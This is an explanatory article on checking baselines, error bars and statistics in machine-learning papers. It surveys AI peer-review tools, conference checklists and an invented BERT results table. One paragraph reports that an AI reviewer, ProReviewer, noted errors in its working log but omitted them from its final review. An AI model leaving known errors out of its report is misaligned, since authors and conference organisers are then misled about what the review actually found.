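Newer systems find more errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The numerical errors included abstracts that disagreed with the results and percentages that added up to more than 100. On the machine-learning papers, the two best systems, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions and Skepthical, found 91.1% of the numerical errors. Skepthical is the researchers' own system and checks numbers by running code. Most of the twelve systems had false-positive rates below 10%.

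The choice of model mattered most. When asked in one sentence to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 80% of the numerical errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 13%. With detailed instructions, Gemini found 58% and Claude Opus 4.7 found 79%, which rose to 91% when Claude could also run code and use other tools. Readers therefore can't tell much from "checked by AI" unless they also know the model and the instructions.

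Systems built to write whole reviews can do much worse. *ProReviewer* (2026) introduced a reviewer based on a small model and tested it on 115 papers with one planted error each. The reviewer mentioned 27% of the errors, more than any other system in the comparison. One of the main reasons it missed the rest was that it overlooked numerical inconsistencies. In some other cases, it recorded the error in its working log but left it out of the review.

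A reviewer that notices a wrong number may still barely lower its score. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) changed five numbers in each of 60 papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews by language models quoted a wrong number, but the scores fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. A conference that looked only at the scores would have missed the errors.

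Nguyen and Bagci propose preventing such errors during writing. In their system, an AI agent that types a number into a paper also writes a few lines of code that compute it from the raw results, and a program reruns the code after each edit. When the check ran automatically, it removed every planted error. When it was only available as an optional tool, their main writing agent left as many errors as it did with no check. The check can't verify that the code computes what the sentence describes. Authors who don't keep raw results in usable form can run a tool such as *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which compares numbers in the text with the tables and checks totals, percentages and sample sizes.

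Conferences have begun to offer authors automated checks. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a paper into parts, checks each one with Gemini models and combines the reports. Two computer-science conferences, STOC and ICML, tried it on more than 4,700 submissions. NeurIPS (2026) then offered it to its authors. ICLR did the same in September 2026 and kept the feedback from reviewers, according to *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues), which warns that the tool can flag correct statements and miss real flaws. Google opened a public version, Deep Review, on October 14, 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors*).

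The published accuracy figures for Google's tool are for mathematical proofs, not results tables. The tool found 26 of 29 known errors in published papers, while a single call to the same model found 16. The paper reports this as a 34% improvement, but the gain is 34 percentage points, which is a relative improvement of more than 60%.

The author surveys need checking too. The paper states that 90.7% of 733 ICML respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, but *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, gives 73.3% of 869. Neither explains the difference. The extra 136 respondents can't account for it, because even if none of them had found the feedback helpful, the share would have fallen only to 76.5%. For STOC, the paper reports that 85.1% of 124 respondents saw an improvement in clarity, but no whole number of people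 gives that percentage, since 105 would be 84.7% and 106 would be 85.5%. This discrepancy is probably harmless, as three people may have skipped the question, and 103 of 121 is 85.1%.

### What arithmetic cannot detect

A row can pass every check on the printed numbers even when the comparison is unfair. A BERT model trained at a poor learning rate still labels a whole number of documents correctly, and its precision and recall are still consistent with each other. Scores also pass if they come from the best of fifty seeds, from settings chosen on the test set, or from the gzip classifier's two guesses per text.

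Missing information is also hard for automated checkers to detect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that none caught were all deleted passages. A missing SVM row or an unreported tuning budget is a similar omission, though a checker with knowledge of the field may detect the missing row. Google's tool suggests missing comparisons, and 31% of ICML respondents said its feedback had led them to run new experiments. But if a paper doesn't report how many settings its authors tried for each baseline, only they can supply that number.

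## What reviewers can ask for

Reviewers can ask authors for information missing from a table, but this takes time for both, and reviewers have little to spare. ACL Rolling Review (2026), which organizes peer review for the main language-processing conferences, received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, and submissions are growing far faster than its capacity to review them. Reviewers therefore do best to start with checks that take minutes, and to ask for new experiments only if an important claim is still in doubt.

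### From the caption to new experiments

The following invented table shows accuracies in percent, and its caption defines "±" as the standard deviation over seeds. The imaginary paper's abstract claims an improvement of up to 3.4 points over BERT.

| Method | R52 | Ohsumed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, copied from an earlier paper | 96.2 | 70.7 |
| BERT, authors' rerun, five seeds | 97.1 ± 0.2 | 73.5 ± 0.5 |
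| Proposed method, one run | **97.3** | **74.1** |

A reviewer could work through it in this order:

1. Read the captions and footnotes. BERT has five runs here and the proposed method has one, so the bold scores compare a single run with a mean.
2. Check provenance and bold type. The 3.4 points are the gain over the copied BERT score on Ohsumed. Over the authors' own BERT runs, the gains are only 0.2 and 0.6 points.
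3. Run the arithmetic. R52 has 2,568 test documents, so 0.2 points is about 5 documents. Ohsumed has 4,043, so 0.6 points is about 24.
4. Compare the baseline scores with the literature. The rerun BERT matches the best BERT scores in the survey by Scherp and colleagues (97.13 and 73.54), so there is no sign of undertuning. The copied scores match none of the survey's BERT rows. They do match the RoBERTa scores in *BertGCN*, so the authors may have copied the wrong row.
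5. Look for search ranges and run counts in the text, the appendix and the authors' checklist. The table doesn't show how many settings the authors tried for each method, or whether the proposed method's single run is the best of several.
6. Ask for new experiments if the claim still depends on them.

The arithmetic already makes the claim doubtful. If BERT's scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five BERT runs would average about 97.3 on R52 and 74.1 on Ohsumed, the same as the scores in bold. On R52, a lead of five documents can't be significant at the 5% level, because even if the two models disagreed on only those five documents, the p-value would be 0.0625. On Ohsumed, a lead of 24 documents is significant only if the models disagree on fewer than about 150 documents, or 3.7% of the test set. Two separately trained models that each get a quarter of the documents wrong would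 probably disagree on more.

Before asking for more runs, the reviewer can also work out what they could show. Suppose the authors ran their method four more times on each dataset, and its means and spread turned out the same as in the table. The gains would be 0.2 ± 0.29 and 0.6 ± 0.73 points, so neither interval would exclude zero. With ten runs per method they would be 0.2 ± 0.19 and 0.6 ± 0.47, which allows for the seeds but not for the choice of test documents. Reaching ten runs would take 28 new training runs in all, including ten for BERT. The authors may prefer to change the claim, and the review can offer them that choice:

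> The abstract claims a gain of up to 3.4 points over a BERT score copied from elsewhere. Over the paper's own BERT runs, the gains are 0.2 points on R52 and 0.6 on Ohsumed, or about 5 and 24 test documents. Both are close to one standard deviation of the BERT runs, and the proposed method has only one run, so the results do not yet show that it is better than BERT. To support the claim, the paper needs (a) the number of settings and runs for each method, and the data used to choose between them; (b) a paired test on the saved predictions; and (c) about ten runs per method. Without (c), the paper could reasonably claim that the method performs about as well as BERT. The copied BERT scores are also the same as published scores for RoBERTa, so it would help to check their source. A linear SVM would be an optional extra baseline that takes little compute.

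This follows ACL Rolling Review's advice that the area chair, who recommends a decision on the paper, should be able to understand a criticism without reading the whole paper. It also makes clear what would change the reviewer's mind. That matters if the authors revise and resubmit, because a reviewer who sees the paper again should not normally raise new problems.

Timing also limits what a reviewer can usefully ask for. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, authors can't revise their paper during the review. According to the NeurIPS handbook (2026), they can report new results in their replies, but the original submission remains the basis for the decision. Authors can easily include a missing run count or a paired test in a reply, but probably not a new hyperparameter search for six baselines.

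### What venues require in 2026

ACL Rolling Review gives its reviewers a coded list of common problems in papers. R1 covers baselines tuned too poorly for a fair comparison and best results reported from an unknown number of trials. Both problems include cases of prompt tuning. R5 covers missing or unsuitable assessments of statistical significance. A reviewer of the invented table could cite R1 and R5. G2 covers reliance on a bad precedent and would apply to a paper that omits an SVM only because earlier papers did.

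ACL Rolling Review also has authors complete a checklist when they submit. It asks them to describe their hyperparameter search, including experiments they stopped early or that didn't lead to their best results. They also have to give the computing budget for the whole project and say whether each score is from a single run, a mean or a maximum. They should state the size of the test set even for a well-known benchmark.

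No question on the checklist covers whether the baselines were tuned as carefully as the proposed method. Authors could truthfully answer "yes" to every question about their experiments and still present an unfair table, so reviewers have to ask about this themselves.

NeurIPS asks for error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments that support a paper's main claims. Authors should state which sources of variation the error bars cover, how they calculated them, and whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error. Williams considers this guidance useful but incomplete, noting that separate error bars for each method do not account for pairing. Williams found a satisfactory comparison of models in only one of five papers reviewed for a recent leading conference.

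Others think the rule already goes too far. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, agrees that checking whether a result is stable is good, but objects to what he calls "statistics creep". In 2023 NeurIPS asked only whether authors had reported error bars or other information about significance, and in 2024 it added the more detailed requirements. Most of the details take only a line to write, though, and readers can't interpret a "±" without some of them.

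Both venues allow authors to answer "no" if they explain why, and neither treats a "no" in itself as grounds for rejection, so honest authors aren't worse off than those who answer "yes" to every question. NeurIPS, for example, accepts the explanation that error bars would take too much computation. Reviewers can still object to an unsupported claim, since NeurIPS (2026) also tells them to judge whether the results support the claims.

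The most direct question about baselines comes from outside these conferences, in *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a checklist of 32 items that 19 researchers from several fields agreed on. Item 5f asks authors to justify that they compared their models with appropriate baselines, and the guidance for it asks how they trained and optimized those baselines.

REFORMS is meant for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, such as a claim about how predictable people's lives are. It isn't intended for papers that introduce a new text classifier, although Kapoor and colleagues expect parts of it to be useful for them. A reviewer of such a paper can ask the question from REFORMS but can't present it as a rule of the venue.

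### Whether checklists change practice

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analyzed 10,405 checklists from submissions to four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. These submissions reported hyperparameters, validation scores and summary statistics such as means and error bars more often than papers from before the checklist. However, the later figures come from the submitters' own answers and the earlier ones from a manual check of the papers, so some of the increase may be overclaiming.

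Authors do seem to overclaim. Submissions with more "yes" answers were generally accepted more often, but those with "yes" to every item were accepted less often than this trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box without checking. They also cite NeurIPS 2019, where 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but the share dropped to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had to confirm it.

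It is unclear how much the NeurIPS checklist increased the sharing of code and data, though it is often cited as a success. Kapoor and colleagues write that about half of NeurIPS papers came with code and data in 2018, and over 75% of submissions did in 2019, after the conference introduced the checklist. A comparison of two years can't separate the checklist's effect from other changes in the field. The 75% also probably doesn't describe what reviewers had in front of them, because Magnusson and colleagues give almost the same figure, 74.4%, for the final versions of accepted papers.

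More recent evidence is less encouraging. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that accepted papers would include their completed checklists, so anyone can now read the answers. For *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), Jinnath and Zhao collected 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. They judged 44.9% of the explanations for "no" to be poor or in bad faith, because they were brief or empty. In 6% of the checklists, the answer to a main question contradicted the answer to one of its follow-up questions.

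These percentages cover the whole checklist, including its questions on ethics and consent, so authors may be more or less careful about tuning and error bars than about the checklist as a whole. Short answers also aren't always written in bad faith. "One run, for lack of computing time" is seven words, but it gives a reviewer the information they need. The minimum word count that Jinnath and Zhao recommend could just lead authors to write longer excuses.

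Checklists probably lead authors to report more, but neither study measured whether they also make comparisons fairer. A "yes" is most useful to a reviewer as a pointer to the section where the information should be. If the information is missing, the reviewer can make a specific complaint that is easy to verify.

### When ten runs cost too much

Many authors can't afford repeated runs and full tuning. Most university groups can't run a model with 35 billion parameters ten times, or do a long hyperparameter search for every baseline of that size. If reviewers required both for every paper, research on large models would be left to a few companies, and small groups couldn't publish evidence against those companies' claims.

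But a lack of money doesn't make a single run more informative. The 24-document lead on Ohsumed is just as likely to be luck in a paper from a small group as in one from a large company. The fairest response is to accept that the runs are missing and ask for a claim that the available evidence supports.

The objection is also weaker for much of text classification than for large language models. A linear SVM needs only one run, and fine-tuning BERT on Ohsumed uses only 3,357 training documents. The invented table reports five runs of BERT. Unless the proposed method takes much more compute to train, it could have been run five times too.

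When more training would take too much compute, reviewers can ask for several things that take less. A confidence interval around each score takes the least, because it needs no training. ACL Rolling Review suggests Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are calculated from the number of correct answers and the size of the test set. For the proposed method's 97.3% on R52, the 95% interval runs from 96.6% to 97.9%, which includes BERT's 97.1%. A reviewer can calculate this from the printed table. If the authors have saved both models' predictions, a paired test is better. Neither calculation covers the variation between training runs, and the authors need to say so.

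Authors can also repeat runs on only their smallest datasets. Ohsumed has about half as many training documents as R52, and BERT's spread is more than twice as large on it, so extra runs are more useful there. Repeated runs on Ohsumed can't replace repeated runs on R52, because the spread can differ greatly between datasets, but they would give the paper one well-supported comparison instead of two weak ones.

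Reviewers can ask for the tuning budget, which takes only a sentence to state. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* lists the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the bounds for each hyperparameter, the best configuration, and how it was chosen. For example, the paper could say, "For each method, we trained once at each of five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy." Five trials may be too few to find either method's best score, but readers can see that both methods were tuned equally and limit their conclusions accordingly.

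Finally, authors can narrow the claim. The invented paper could say that its method performs about as well as BERT on two topic datasets. If the method also trains faster or needs less memory, the paper may not have to show anything more. The claim of similar performance still needs a margin of error. Authors may fear that a modest claim will lead to rejection, so this option depends on reviewers not penalizing it.

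### Predictions and code

A reviewer can almost always ask for the saved predictions. In the invented table, the six runs per dataset (five of BERT and one of the proposed method) produced 39,666 predicted labels in total, which would fit in a file smaller than most photographs. These predictions allow a paired test, but they would not show how the authors chose their settings or whether they left out any runs.

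Reviewers can ask for the baseline's configuration as well as the new method's code, because NeurIPS asks for the exact commands needed to reproduce the main results and counts the baselines among those results. They can't insist on either, because NeurIPS accepts "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer and doesn't allow rejection for missing code alone unless the code is central to the contribution.

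Releasing code is useful even if reviewers don't run it. People found the flaw in the gzip classifier's scoring after publication because they could read the released program. In the data of Magnusson and colleagues, code made more difference than any other checklist item to how reproducible reviewers considered a submission, with a gap of 0.30 on a five-point scale, but it made almost no difference to whether the conferences accepted the paper.

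A promise to share material later is much less useful. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers in biomedical and related journals whose authors had said they would share their data on request. The researchers who asked did not get the data for 1,669 of the papers (93%). Reviewers who consider the predictions important should ask authors to release them with the paper.

### Asking for too much

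A reviewer can also make comparisons worse by demanding more than the claim requires. The most familiar example is rejecting a paper because its method doesn't have the highest score. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers that a top score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution, and that lacking one is not a problem if the authors never claimed it. NeurIPS (2026) considers new insights into existing methods, or gains in efficiency, as valuable as a new method. Reviewers who insist on a top score reward authors for reporting their best seed or leaving out a strong baseline.

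In the survey by Scherp and colleagues, RoBERTa scores 75.08 on Ohsumed, a point higher than the proposed method in the invented table. If the paper claims the best result on Ohsumed, it needs a RoBERTa row. If it claims only that a new component improves BERT, it needs a comparison with plain BERT, and a RoBERTa row is interesting but not necessary.

ACL Rolling Review accepts a missing experiment as a weakness only if the paper's claim depends on it, and expects the reviewer to explain why. Otherwise the request belongs among the suggestions. ACL Rolling Review is especially wary of requests for comparisons with closed commercial models, since researchers often can't tell whether the test documents were in the models' training data. Such a comparison may still be necessary if the paper claims that fine-tuned encoders are more accurate than the commercial models people use.

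Reviewers should also consider when a baseline appeared. At ACL Rolling Review, they can fault authors for missing highly relevant work only if it was published at least three months before submission, and a preprint doesn't count as published. NeurIPS treats preprints and published papers alike. Its 2026 cut-off was March 1, and a submission can't be rejected because of a comparison with work that appeared online after that date. These rules don't excuse leaving out older baselines such as an SVM or BERT.

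A long list of baselines leaves fewer tuning runs for each method, which makes every row of the table less reliable even though the table looks more thorough. Suppose a group has compute for 60 tuning runs. With three methods in the table, each can have 20. If reviewers ask for nine more baselines, each method gets five, and the authors will be tempted to give their own method more. It is a better use of the same 60 runs to name the one or two baselines that could overturn the claim and ask the authors to tune those properly.

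Reviewers sometimes make the opposite complaint, that a method is too simple. ACL Rolling Review warns against this too, because simple methods are less brittle and easier to use in practice. Much of the evidence on weak baselines comes from papers that tuned an old method and found it nearly as good as the new ones. If reviewers reject such papers for lack of novelty, authors will have little reason to tune old methods, and the scores for those methods in later tables will still be too low.
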